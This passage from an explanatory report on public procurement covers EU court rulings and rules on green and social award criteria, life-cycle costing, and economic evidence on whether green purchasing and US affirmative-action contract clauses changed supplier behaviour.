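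The Court upheld this kind of criterion in 2002, in *Concordia Bus Finland* (case C-513/99). It held that an award criterion need not be purely economic, so cleaner air did not have to save the city money. The criterion was linked to the contract because the buses that earned the points were the ones that would drive the route. It was not discriminatory merely because few firms could meet it and one of them belonged to the city. However, the buyer must state the criterion in advance and treat bidders equally, and the criterion must not give the buyer unlimited freedom of choice.

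Austria's federal government went further in a contract for electricity for its offices in Carinthia, which used about 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year. Price counted for 55% of the score and renewable energy for 45%. The renewable points depended on how much renewable electricity bidders said they could supply to all their customers, rather than on the power the offices would use, and only the amount above 22.5 gigawatt-hours counted. The government did not ask for proof of where the electricity came from.

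In *EVN and Wienstrom* (C-448/01), decided in 2003, the Court accepted the criterion's environmental aim and its 45% weight. The criterion did not have to increase the supply of renewable power to be lawful, but the Court found it unlawful for two other reasons.

The first was that the government could not verify the bidders' answers and had no plans to try. If a buyer awards points for claims it never checks, an honest bidder can lose to one that exaggerates, so the bidders are not treated equally. Buyers of green electricity can now ask for guarantees of origin, certificates that official bodies issue for each megawatt-hour of renewable power.

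The other defect was that the criterion rewarded bidders for renewable electricity beyond the amount the contract required. Suppose one bidder produces 30 gigawatt-hours a year, all from hydropower, and a second produces 1,000 from hydropower and far more from coal. Either could supply the offices entirely with renewable power, but the second would get many more points because it is bigger. The Court found that the criterion had no link to the subject matter of the contract and gave large producers an unjustified advantage. It added that when a review body strikes down an award criterion, the buyer must cancel the competition rather than ignore the criterion and pick a winner, so a badly drafted green criterion can delay a purchase by months.

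The coffee case began in 2008, when the Dutch province of North Holland wanted a firm to supply and run its coffee machines. It asked for coffee and tea with the EKO label for organic products and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade. Under the Max Havelaar label, importers had to pay growers a price that covered their costs plus a premium, offer them advance financing and build long-term relationships with them. Bidders could earn points if the sugar, milk and cocoa also had the labels. They also had to explain how they met the province's "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business".

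In *Commission v Netherlands* (C-368/10), decided in 2012, the Court of Justice upheld several of the Commission's complaints about a Dutch province's tender. It held that the province should have described the requirements behind the labels instead of naming the labels, and should have let bidders prove compliance in other ways. The Court also found that the demand for sustainable and socially responsible business was too vague and was not something a buyer could check when assessing a firm's professional ability.

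But the Court rejected the Commission's claim that points for fair-trade ingredients had no link to the contract. It held that an award criterion need not concern a physical property of the product, so the criterion could reward fair trade even though fair trade affects growers' earnings and not the taste of the sugar. The link was sufficient because the criterion covered the ingredients that the supplier would put in these machines. The points did not depend on what the firm bought for its other customers.

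The 2014 directive wrote much of this into law. Article 67(3) allows award criteria that relate to the goods or services "in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle", including their production and trading. Article 43 relaxed the ruling on labels, so North Holland could now require a specific label if it meets the article's five conditions. A European city could presumably also require decent wages in the factory that sews its police uniforms, as San Francisco did, as long as the requirement applied only to the city's own order.

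### Where the rule stops

In recital 97, part of the directive's introduction, the European Parliament and Council explain what the link allows and excludes. A buyer may require that a manufacturer used no toxic chemicals in making the purchased goods, or that a cleaning firm uses energy-efficient machines on the job. The buyer may not set conditions on "general corporate policy" or require bidders to have a particular policy on social or environmental responsibility. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

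The directive allows conditions on a product and how it is made but forbids most conditions on the company as a whole. A city can require its paper to come from a mill that runs on renewable energy, but it cannot require the paper company to adopt a net-zero target for all its mills. This restriction would be a serious obstacle to conditions on an AI developer's other models. The main exception is exclusion grounds, which concern the whole firm but mostly punish specific wrongdoing, such as breaking the law. Public buyers cannot use them to demand good policies from firms that have done nothing wrong.

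There are decent reasons for this limit. Small firms may make a clean product but have no sustainability department to write policies. Without the limit, a supplier to 50 cities could also face 50 different definitions of responsible business, and a city could choose a policy that only its favourite local firm has.

The limit also means that a government can buy green electricity without reducing total emissions. An electricity company can assign its existing hydropower to public offices and sell its coal power to everyone else. A condition on the company's whole output would prevent this, but it would have no link to the government's purchase. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law organisation, counts the subject-matter requirement among the "concrete hurdles" to sustainable procurement and wants the EU to revise the requirement's definition.

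### Life-cycle costing

A buyer who thinks only about the purchase price can overlook most of what it will eventually pay. For public buildings, operation, energy and maintenance make up 60% to 80% of the cost, ECOS estimates. In Article 68, the European Parliament and Council set out an alternative called life-cycle costing, which adds up the costs from purchase to disposal:

**Life-cycle cost = purchase + use + maintenance + disposal + (emissions × price per tonne)**

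The buyer or other users pay the first four costs. The last, the cost of pollution, falls on society, and the buyer may include it only if its monetary value can be determined and verified. The pollution can occur at any stage of the product's life, including manufacture. If the buyer counts several pollutants, each is priced separately.

Suppose a city needs a van that will drive 20,000 kilometres a year for ten years. The diesel van uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, at €1.50 a litre. The electric van uses 25 kilowatt-hours over the same distance, at 20 cents each. Burning a litre of diesel emits about 2.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and generating a kilowatt-hour emits 0.2 kilograms in this example. The city prices carbon dioxide at €100 a tonne. For simplicity, the calculation ignores inflation and interest. The prices are invented:

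| Cost over ten years | Diesel van | Electric van |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €32,000 | €50,000 |
| Fuel or electricity | €24,000 | €10,000 |
| Maintenance | €10,000 | €6,000 |
| Disposal | €300 | €1,000 |
| Subtotal without emissions | €66,300 | €67,000 |
| Carbon dioxide | €4,240 | €1,000 |
| **Total** | **€70,540** | **€68,000** |

The electric van costs €18,000 more to buy, but its total cost is €2,540 lower once the city prices emissions. Savings on energy and maintenance cover most of the extra purchase price. The van also saves 32.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is enough to make its total cost lower at any carbon price above about €22 a tonne.

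The result depends on the assumptions. If the vans were driven half as far and needed half the maintenance, the diesel van would win by about €8,000. A buyer who chose the distance or the carbon price after opening the bids could therefore decide the winner. Article 68 guards against this by requiring the buyer to state in advance its method and the data bidders must provide. A method for pricing pollution must also be objective, open to all interested parties and usable by a normally careful firm with reasonable effort.

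The 2009 version of the Clean Vehicles Directive set out a common method for vehicles, which priced carbon dioxide at €30 to €40 a tonne and let buyers use up to double that. Even at €30, the electric van in the example would have come out ahead, though only by about €270. The EU dropped the method in the 2019 revision and relied on the quotas instead, which are easier for a buyer to apply but don't account for how far each vehicle will drive.

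### The regulation proposed in September 2026

The Commission's proposed Public Procurement Act would replace the directive and two related ones with a single regulation. A regulation applies directly, without national implementing laws, so member states would lose much of their room to add stricter rules, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Bellona Europa, an environmental group, welcomes this because common rules would help create a market for low-carbon products. But the regulation could also hold back a country that wants stricter rules than its neighbours.

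Article 98 of the proposal would set a minimum weight of 30% for quality, rising to 50% for labour-intensive contracts. A buyer could still award on price alone if it secured quality in another way, such as through the specification or performance clauses. The European Transport Workers' Federation therefore overstates the change in *Public procurement revision* when it praises the proposal for removing price-only awards.

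Groups that often disagree support the shift. IRU (2026), which represents road transport companies, calls it a significant step towards competition on quality. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, Esther Lynch, the head of the European Trade Union Confederation, said that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder had been "a disaster" for services and workers. The European Parliament had already criticised awards based solely on the lowest price.

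Others doubt that the minimum will do much for the environment. A coalition of campaigners, unions and businesses objects in the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026) that environmental and social aims would share the 30% with technical merit, staff qualifications, innovation and a preference for European suppliers. The environment's share affects how much more a greener bidder can charge. Under the price formula used earlier for police shirts, with price now worth 70 points, a bidder that earned 30 points for the environment against a rival's zero could charge 75% more and still tie. If the environment counted for only six points, the bidder could charge about 9% more.

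The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on the procurement reform in April 2026 and a positive one "with reservations" in June. According to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft from before the final proposal, the quality minimum had attracted some of the criticism. The firm expects the minimum to matter mainly for smaller contracts, because large ones usually include quality criteria already.

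Article 50 and Annex VII may do more for the environment than the quality minimum. In sectors with a high environmental impact, buyers would have to include environmental criteria, though they could mostly decide what those criteria are. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission could also set compulsory green requirements for particular products. Under Article 55, social criteria would stay optional in every sector.

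In exchange, the proposal would repeal procurement rules in several sector laws. ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026) warns that the ecodesign law, which covers more than ten sectors, would lose its default weight of 30% for sustainability. A new Commission power to set requirements would replace that default, but ECOS finds no clear priorities or deadlines for using the power. The complaint is fair, because manufacturers have little reason to invest in cleaner production for a requirement that may never come. The vehicle quotas look safer, because the proposal's full title, as given in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), does not list the Clean Vehicles Directive among the laws to be amended or repealed.

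The proposed EU Public Procurement Act would largely keep the requirement that criteria be linked to the subject matter of the contract. According to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026), the proposal names fair trade as a valid consideration for the first time, but only when it is linked to the contract. The office fears another decade of legal uncertainty. It also notes that the proposal would replace a rule in the EU's 2024 corporate due diligence law that lets buyers reward companies for meeting their duties to prevent human rights abuses and environmental damage. Few other rules allow conditions on a supplier's wider conduct, and the replacement would have a narrower basis.

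The rules on labels would also change little. Article 91 again sets five conditions, and the coalition complains that buyers would still have to judge for themselves whether a label is credible.

Parliament's internal market committee is leading its work on the proposal, and governments have begun examining the text in the Council, according to *Negotiation watch*, a tracker run by the procurement consultancy Corvers. Governments' early comments concern the contract thresholds and the European preference, not the environmental rules. In April 2026 the presidents of the Parliament and the Commission, together with the Council presidency, set the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a deal, according to *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The new rules would apply only two years after entering into force, so buyers will probably work under the 2014 directive until at least the end of 2029.

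## Whether green purchasing changed suppliers

A city that buys recycled paper cannot easily tell whether its order led any mill to make more of it. Economists have studied this question for purchases including picnic tables, office cleaning and public buildings, and found sizeable effects in some markets and almost none in others.

### How a green purchase can leave pollution unchanged

Suppose a city requires its cleaning contractor to use less toxic products. A firm that already uses them wins the contract and changes nothing. Firms that use harsher products can decline to bid. *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy* (Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues, 2015) gives this as one reason why green procurement may be weaker than taxes or binding standards.

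Green goods can also move from private customers to public ones. *Buying Green* (Marron 1997) showed that this depends on how production costs change with output. Suppose mills sell 100 tonnes of recycled paper a month, 20 to the government and 80 to private buyers, and the government raises its purchases to 50. If each extra tonne costs more to make than the last, the price rises and some private buyers switch back to ordinary paper. If private purchases fall to 60 tonnes, the government's 30 extra tonnes increase total sales by only 10.

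Economists call this crowding out. The opposite happens if recycled paper gets much cheaper to make as volumes grow, because private buyers then buy more of it too. Marron also found that green purchasing can increase environmental damage in some circumstances, because it can change firms' total output as well as the share that is green.

A single company can do the same reshuffling by sending the recycled paper it already makes to the government and ordinary paper to everyone else.

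To tell whether green contracts changed suppliers, researchers need to compare the winners with similar firms that had no green contracts, since pollution may be falling for other reasons. They can use records from before the contract to check whether the winners were already cleaner or improving faster. The emissions figures should cover the whole company, because figures for the delivered goods alone would miss a supplier that sells its cleaner goods to the government and its dirtier ones to other buyers. A company that pollutes less per unit of output may still pollute more in total if it grows.

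### Recycled products for the American government

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 61 products that manufacturers can make with recycled material. Federal agencies must buy these products with the highest recycled content practicable, unless doing so would reduce competition, delay delivery, worsen performance or raise the price too much. Agencies used these exceptions in only 0.4% of the contracts covered. The programme covers about $88 billion of purchases a year, roughly a sixth of federal procurement.

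Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The Greener, the Better?*, compared 356 listed companies that won at least one of these contracts with 667 that won none, using data from 2007 to 2019. They measured how each winner's emissions changed after its first contract and subtracted the change at the other companies over the same years. The figures cover greenhouse gases from a company's own plants and vehicles and from the energy it buys, including emissions from work for customers other than the government.

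After the first contract, winners' emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5% relative to the other companies. The difference became statistically significant in the second year and grew after that. The two groups had not differed noticeably before the contract, so the programme does not seem to have selected companies that were already cleaner. However, the 5% average is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between sectors.

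Chiappinelli and colleagues could not detect a fall in total emissions. Their best estimate is a drop of 21%, but the margin of error runs from a drop of almost half to a rise of about a fifth. Companies that won contracts also tended to be larger than the others, and the gap widened afterward. A company that grows by 10% while cutting its emissions per dollar by 5% emits 4.5% more. The research they review on carbon pricing tends to find falls in total emissions as well.

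It is also surprising that such small contracts could change a whole company. The average winner received $12.9 million a year from green contracts, counting years in which it won nothing, and had total revenue of $30.9 billion, so the contracts brought in about 4 cents of every $100. Still, there is some evidence that the contracts mattered, since emissions per dollar fell by 13% at winners with above-median green sales and by 4.6% at the rest. The overall result also held when the economists compared winners only with companies that had ordinary government contracts, so government business in general probably does not explain it.

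The explanation for the fall is less certain. In 2024 the economists argued that green contracts led companies to spend more on research and development, which made them cleaner and more productive. Research spending rose as a share of revenue after the first contract, but the data did not distinguish environmental research from other kinds. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chiappinelli, Dalò and colleagues keep the main findings, but the abstract no longer mentions research spending or claims that the effects last.

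Another study, covering 50 countries from 2010 to 2023, suggests that dirtier companies may even have an advantage in winning green contracts. Companies with 1% higher emissions were 1.4% more likely to win, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Green contracts may reward dirty firms*. Giulia Sargiacomo, one of the researchers, thinks governments use the contracts to push suppliers with room for improvement. But companies with political connections were also 46% more likely to win, which has little to do with the environment. Winners' emissions fell afterwards, though dirtier companies often have cheap ways to cut emissions and might have used them without a contract.

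### Cleaning contracts in Sweden

Lundberg and colleagues studied which firms decide to bid. They collected data on 337 Swedish public procurements of cleaning services from 2009 and 2010, which drew 4,699 bids. The average procurement had between four and five green criteria. Most included rules on chemicals, ecolabels for cleaning products or a requirement that the firm have an environmental management system (a set of procedures for tracking and reducing its environmental impact).

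In their model, a firm bids if the profit it can expect is at least as large as the cost of taking part:

**(Bid − cost of the work) × chance of winning ≥ cost of bidding and adapting**

A firm that would earn €10,000 from a contract and has a one-in-five chance of winning it will spend at most €2,000 on preparing a bid and meeting the green criteria. Demanding criteria should therefore drive some firms away. If the same firms bid with or without a criterion, they can probably meet it at little cost and have probably not invested in anything to do so.

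Most of the criteria had little effect on who bid. Requiring an environmental management system discouraged firms from bidding, but this result disappeared when the economists used a broader definition of potential bidders. Ecolabel requirements attracted bidders, perhaps because firms that already used labelled products saw a chance to profit from them. Rules on chemicals and management systems made bids more likely to be disqualified, which suggests that firms had trouble understanding the rules or proving that they complied.

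The buyers did not seem very committed either. Only 10% of the procurements included plans to check whether the supplier kept its environmental promises. Lundberg and colleagues could not identify a specific environmental objective behind the green criteria in any of the procurements.

The economists concluded that green criteria had at best a weak effect on suppliers. They observed bids but not the products cleaners used, so their data cannot rule out small improvements. A firm could have switched to a milder detergent at the same price without changing its decision to bid. The evidence is stronger against the hope that the contracts would make firms invest.

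In *Market response to environmental policy via public procurement*, Drake, Lundberg and Lundberg (2024) later compared Swedish cleaning contracts under two sets of rules, the second with more explicit green ambitions. They again doubted that environmental criteria influenced bids enough to make green procurement an effective policy.

### Green buildings in California

In the 2000s some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a standard under which buildings earn points for features such as efficient energy use or bicycle racks. These rules did not apply to private developers. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) investigated whether developers adopted the standard anyway.

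The study compared 26 cities that had such a policy with 180 that did not, using data from 2001 to 2008. It matched cities by population and by the share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. The comparison leaves out California's four largest cities because they had no suitable match.

For each year a green purchasing policy was in place, a city had about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED than similar cities did. That is nearly 30% of the 7.4 private registrations the average city had over the whole period. The policies added only 0.56 government buildings a year, so the private response was almost four times as large as the direct effect.

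A city that adopts a green policy may also favour green private projects in other ways, such as by giving them permits faster. Simcoe and Toffel therefore looked at neighbouring cities that had no such policy. Private registrations there rose by 0.15 a year, about 12% of those cities' average total.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which architects and builders had little reason to learn the LEED standard before developers wanted it, and developers were reluctant to use it while few architects knew it. The policies guaranteed some work on city buildings for people with LEED training. Cities with a policy gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one, and those professionals could then work for private clients. The effect was no larger in greener cities, so the policies probably did more than advertise LEED to people who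 already wanted green buildings.

Simcoe and Toffel also ran a stricter test that compared each city with itself before and after the policy. In that test, the increase in adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in neighbouring cities was. Registration is only a declaration of intent, and they did not measure the buildings' energy use. Developers also had their own reasons to adopt LEED, since certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more.

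Other researchers have found private markets responding in the same direction. Corts (2010), whose work Simcoe and Toffel build on, found that more filling stations sold ethanol where governments bought vehicles that could run on it. According to Chiappinelli and colleagues, Lindström and colleagues (2020) found that the Swedish public sector's purchases of organic food had a positive effect on organic farming. These cases resemble Marron's second scenario, in which public demand makes a green product easier for everyone to supply.

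### Firms that sell to European governments

In *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?*, Krieger and Zipperer (2022) linked green contract awards in Germany to a survey of firms. Winning a green contract raised the probability that a firm introduced a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for the effect, perhaps because one contract matters more to them. Winning a contract had no significant effect on how firms made their products.

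That last result is discouraging for buyers who care about how goods are made, because a firm can add a greener product to its catalogue without changing its existing production lines. The survey also recorded whether firms had introduced such products, but not how much pollution this avoided.

In *The Role of Government Contracting in Corporate Environmental Policies*, Huang (2025) used the EU's 2014 procurement directives as a natural experiment, comparing American companies that had already won contracts from EU public buyers with others that never had. After 2014, the green share of EU buyers' contracts rose by about 5 percentage points by value. American factories that use certain toxic chemicals must report them, along with any new steps to reduce pollution at the source, such as preventing leaks or changing a process. Companies with EU contracts reported nearly 4% more of these steps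 after the reform, and the two groups had not diverged before it.

It is not certain that the directives caused the difference. It appeared in 2014, but member states had until April 2016 to write the directives into national law. Companies that sell to European governments probably also sell to European firms and consumers, who may have been asking for cleaner products at the same time. Huang tested for pressure from corporate customers and found that government customers drove the change, but it is hard to rule out every other European influence. The outcome is also a count of measures taken, so it does not show how much pollution each one prevented.

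### Why the results differ

Chiappinelli and colleagues credit the American programme's design, which in principle favours the product with the most recycled material. The EPA advises agencies to use a range of recycled content instead of only a minimum, because manufacturers may treat a minimum as a target. In the Swedish cleaning contracts, by contrast, firms had to meet green criteria, and half of the procurements then went to the lowest bidder.

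This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Californian cities also set a minimum and private developers still followed. Chiappinelli and colleagues infer the competition for recycled content from the programme's rules. Their data record whether a contract was for a listed product, but not whether the agency chose the offer with the most recycled material.

A better explanation may be that suppliers extend a green practice to other customers when they pay for it once, but not when they pay for it on every job. An architect who passes the LEED exam can use that knowledge on any later building, and a factory that has learned to use recycled plastic can sell the resulting products to anyone. A cleaning firm, however, bears the cost of labelled detergent on every job. It can use that detergent at the town hall and the old one elsewhere, and it has no reason to switch for customers who do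 not ask.

Common standards make such one-off investments more attractive to suppliers. The cleaning firm would not spend €15,000 on new equipment to qualify for one procurement with an expected profit of €2,000. If ten similar buyers asked for the same equipment, the firm's expected profit would be €20,000, more than the equipment would cost. In California, about 90% of the cities' purchasing rules for green buildings named LEED, whereas the Swedish buyers used 28 different green criteria in various combinations.

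Buyers may settle on a poor standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn that governments could lock a market into a standard that companies designed to prevent stricter regulation.

Buyers also have more influence when they make up a large part of the market. Simcoe and Toffel cite a figure that governments accounted for about 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and they caution against expecting similar spillovers where the public share is small.

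These explanations are hard to separate because the cases differ in almost every respect. German researchers have begun to compare designs within one country. *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards* uses survey data on 5,127 firms and finds that procurement requirements are associated with more environmental product innovation. It also argues that buyers who use a standard as a rigid threshold have the opposite effect from those who use it as a flexible benchmark.

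### How far this applies to the EU

Much of the best causal evidence comes from the United States, where the recycling programme differs from most European green procurement. Federal agencies must follow the programme for every product on a fixed list, while the EU's 2014 directives leave most environmental conditions to the buyer. European power stations and heavy industry also pay for their carbon emissions under the EU's trading system. Some may therefore have already made the cheapest cuts, which would leave less for a green contract to achieve.

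The EPA's rule concerns only what a product contains, yet emissions per dollar fell across the contract winners' whole business. This American finding is encouraging for European buyers because EU law forbids most conditions on a supplier's general conduct. A condition on the product may still affect the rest of the company if meeting it requires a new production process.

The total effect also depends on how many contracts contain green conditions. Only about a fifth of larger EU contracts do, and that share can include contracts awarded on price alone, because these may still have green specifications. TenderAlpha, a commercial database covering 50 countries, classifies about 4.5 million of its 85 million contracts (roughly 5%) as green.

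Such figures depend on what counts as green, and some of the conditions they count require very little. In the Swedish cleaning data, 72% of procurements had criteria on chemicals, but this category included requirements to follow the Swedish Environmental Code and EU chemicals law, which firms had to obey anyway. A higher share of green contracts could therefore mean that buyers are requiring more, or only that they are restating existing law more often.

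European contract records also lack the detail needed to show whether green purchasing changed suppliers. When IISD, a sustainable development think tank, tried to estimate emissions from EU purchases, it found that almost no contracts stated quantities, such as the number of vehicles or square metres of building. After it removed unusable records, only 125 vehicle contracts remained. For construction, it estimated that contracts with green criteria saved more than 42,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with conventional building. It had to calculate this from contract values, so the estimate depends on suppliers having delivered the greener buildings they promised.

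## Human-rights clauses in government contracts

A human-rights clause is a contract term that requires a supplier to respect rights such as freedom from discrimination or forced labour. The best-studied example is the equal-employment clause that US federal contracts contained from 1965 to 2025. Researchers know far more about whom American companies employ than about how much European suppliers pollute, because large US employers report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year. Economists can therefore check whether a company's workforce changed after it won a federal contract.

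The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give governments a general reason to include human-rights clauses in contracts. Under Principle 5, states should oversee companies that deliver public services affecting human rights, such as a firm that runs a care home. Under Principle 6, which covers ordinary purchases, states should promote respect for human rights among the businesses they deal with. Unlike the ILO's 1949 convention on labour clauses, the principles are not legally binding, and they do not specify what a purchasing officer should write in a contract or how to check it.

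### Equal employment under Executive Order 11246

Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965, required federal contractors to look for barriers to equal employment and remove them. This went further than the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which had already outlawed discrimination in all but the smallest private firms.

*Executive Order 11246* (1965), reproduced by the National Archives, set out the clause that agencies had to put in their contracts. The contractor promised not to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin or, from 1967, sex. It also promised to take "affirmative action" in recruitment, pay, promotion, layoffs and training. It had to open its books to investigators and put the same clause in its subcontracts.

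The clause covered all of a contractor's facilities unless the Secretary of Labor exempted one that was unrelated to the contract. A company that made army trucks in Ohio therefore had the same duties at its lawnmower plant in Georgia. EU procurement law mostly forbids company-wide conditions like this one. Contractors employed more than a fifth of the American workforce.

Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 also had to write an affirmative action plan for each establishment and update it every year. In the plan, the firm compared the makeup of its workforce in each group of jobs with that of the qualified people it could reasonably recruit nearby. If 20% of the qualified machinists in the area were Black but only 10% of a factory's machinists were, the factory had to set a goal and a timetable for closing the gap.

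The firm then had to make a "good faith" effort to reach the goal, but missing it was not in itself a breach. Research cited in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) found that, in a sample of contractors from the 1970s, firms that set higher goals hired more minority workers but rarely met those goals.

At first, 13 purchasing agencies enforced the order, some much more thoroughly than others. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter moved the work to a single office in the Department of Labor, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP). After that, the officials who checked a contractor's employment record were no longer the ones who needed its products. If an agency did not carry out a penalty within thirty days, the Secretary of Labor could do so directly.

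### Few reviews and 43 debarments

The OFCCP checked contractors through compliance reviews. Each establishment it selected had to submit its plan and its records of hiring, promotion and dismissal. Officials examined these documents, then visited the site if they suspected a violation.

*Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) reviewed about 2% of some 200,000 contractor establishments a year. At that rate, most establishments could expect to wait decades for a review. About 78% of the reviews since 2010 had found no violation, and about 2% had found discrimination. These figures do not show how many contractors discriminated, because the OFCCP did not choose establishments at random and had no good method for finding the riskiest ones.

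GAO also found that close to 85% of the establishments reviewed in 2015 did not submit their plans within 30 days of the request, although all of them were already supposed to have an up-to-date plan. Some had probably received extensions, but others may have started writing only after the request arrived. From 2022, the OFCCP required contractors to certify each year that they had a plan, and it began selecting firms for review if they failed to certify.

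Enforcement on building sites was no better documented. Between 2014 and 2018, the federal government committed $145 billion to construction contracts with 9,474 contractors. The Department of Labor's own Office of Inspector General reported the lack of evidence for adequate enforcement in *OFCCP Did Not Show It Adequately Enforced EEO Requirements on Federal Construction* (2020).

When reviewers found a violation, the order required them to try persuasion before cancelling a contract. Contractors promised by letter to correct minor violations and signed conciliation agreements, which could include back pay, for major ones. In 2004 the office collected $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers, an average of at most about $3,800 each.

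The heaviest penalty was debarment, a ban on federal contracts. By 2001, according to figures Miller cites, the government had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972. About half had refused to write a plan or submit their data, so some lost their contracts over paperwork that most firms could produce easily. The government later reinstated about 60% of the debarred firms, half of those within nine and a half months.

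A penalty that could ruin a firm can deter violations even if it is rarely imposed. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, cites survey evidence that firms feared lawsuits and debarment even when nobody was reviewing them. Employment records can help determine whether that fear changed whom they hired.

### What happened when firms gained and lost contracts

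Miller used reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow establishments before their first federal contract, while they were contractors, and after their last contract. The main sample contained 36,030 establishments belonging to 8,532 firms. The comparison group was made up of establishments that never held a contract.

Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at future contractors was not rising relative to the comparison group. It began to rise as soon as they became contractors, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher. The average establishment in the sample had 170 employees, about 23 of them Black, so the increase means only one or two more Black workers per establishment. But Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans in those years.

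The Black share of an establishment's workforce rose by about another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after its last contract ended, even though it no longer had to write plans or submit to reviews. Growth slowed in the main sample, from about 0.32 points a year just before the contract ended to 0.17 points afterwards, but it did not slow in a smaller group of establishments with complete records.

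Miller suggests that the clause led employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff. A firm that had always hired its workers' friends and cousins might train a personnel specialist, develop a job test or build ties with a local school. These investments would help it recognize good Black applicants it would have overlooked before, and it would have no reason to abandon them when the contract ended. The explanation fits the pattern in green procurement, where suppliers seem to extend a practice to other customers when its cost is one-time.

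The data do not prove it, however, because Miller cannot rule out two other explanations. Managers may have changed their opinion of Black workers after employing more of them, or Black employees may have recommended the firm to people they knew.

Persistence also affects what a government gets for its money. Companies often move in and out of federal contracting, and about 57% of the establishments that became contractors during the study later stopped. If employers dropped their new practices when their contracts ended, the clause would protect workers only at the government's current suppliers. If the practices last, former suppliers keep them as new suppliers adopt them, and the clause eventually affects many more workplaces than the government is buying from at any one time.

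The continued rise in the Black share after the duty ended could mean that the duty was never the cause, but the evidence counts against one alternative, establishment growth. Establishments were already growing before their first contract, and growing workplaces tend to hire more Black workers. However, they shrank again around the time they lost their contracts, while the Black share went on rising, and the results hardly changed when Miller accounted for size.

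Miller found no sign that former contractors kept up their efforts in the hope of winning another contract. The Black share of employees rose just as much at firms that never won another contract as at those that did. Gains were larger at companies with several establishments, which the government had been more likely to review. This is consistent with enforcement having played a part, though such companies also differ in other ways from those with only one.

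### A tenfold disagreement

Kurtulus studied more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 and found much smaller effects. The study compared each firm's workforce in the years when it held a contract with the years when it did not, after adjusting for trends in its industry and region. The estimates are easiest to picture in a firm with 10,000 employees:

| Group | Change in share of employees (percentage points) | Change in a firm of 10,000 |
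|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.041 | +4 |
| Black men | +0.040 | +4 |
| Native American women | +0.008 | +1 |
| Native American men | +0.014 | +1 |
| White women | −0.122 | −12 |
| White men | +0.09 | +9 |

Kurtulus found no clear effect on the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers. The losses for white women run against the policy's aim of helping women as well as minorities. White men gained only in management jobs, perhaps because firms hired more managers to handle government work and recruited them from a mostly white, male pool.

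The figures amount to about eight more Black workers in a firm of 10,000, whereas a rise of 0.8 points would mean 80. Miller argues that much of the difference arises because the effect persists after a contract ends. For example, a factory's workforce might be 10% Black for five years, rise steadily to 10.8% during a five-year contract and reach 11.6% five years after the contract ends. The average would be 10.4% in the contract years and about 10.6% in the other ten. Comparing the two would suggest that the contract had slightly reduced Black employment, because the later gains fall in years without a contract.

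The argument is persuasive, and Kurtulus's results partly support it. Firms did not reduce their shares of Black or Native American workers in the two years after losing a contract, and the shares of Black and Native American women kept rising.

The two economists also differ on the 1980s. Kurtulus found the fastest progress in the 1970s and early 1980s. Contractors' lead over other firms in employing Black women grew from 0.05 points in 1973 to 0.24 points in 1983, then fell back below its 1973 level. The decline followed the election of Ronald Reagan, whose administration tried to rescind the order and, when that failed, weakened its enforcement. Between 1979 and 1985 the OFCCP lost 10% of its staff and 20% of its budget. Miller, by contrast, found sizeable effects after the cuts. Part of the apparent decline may come from the same comparison problem, since by 1990 many firms without contracts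 had previously held them.

*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu, 2023) applied Miller's method to the years from 1990 to 2004 and found smaller effects than for the whole period.

They then used records from 2001 to 2014 on individual workers in 19 states and found no increase in the Black share of employees or new hires after a firm won its first contract. Winning a contract can change a workforce for reasons unrelated to the clause, so they also compared contractors just above and below the $50,000 threshold at which firms must write a plan, and found that the plans made no detectable difference.

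Amano-Patiño and colleagues found no effect even among firms that started below the benchmark, which suggests that the lack of effect was not simply because contractors had already met their goals by then. Compliance reviews also did not raise the Black share at the reviewed establishments. The 2025 version of *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* describes a gap between obeying the law as written and making changes that affect who gets hired. A firm could pass its review with a well-kept plan without changing how it recruited.

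Their contract records begin only in 2001, so some firms that look like new contractors may have held contracts in the 1990s and changed their hiring then. Even so, the finding that the reviews had no effect is hard to dismiss. The clause probably changed employers' behavior in its first decades but had become mostly paperwork by its last, although its wording stayed much the same.

### The revocation of the order

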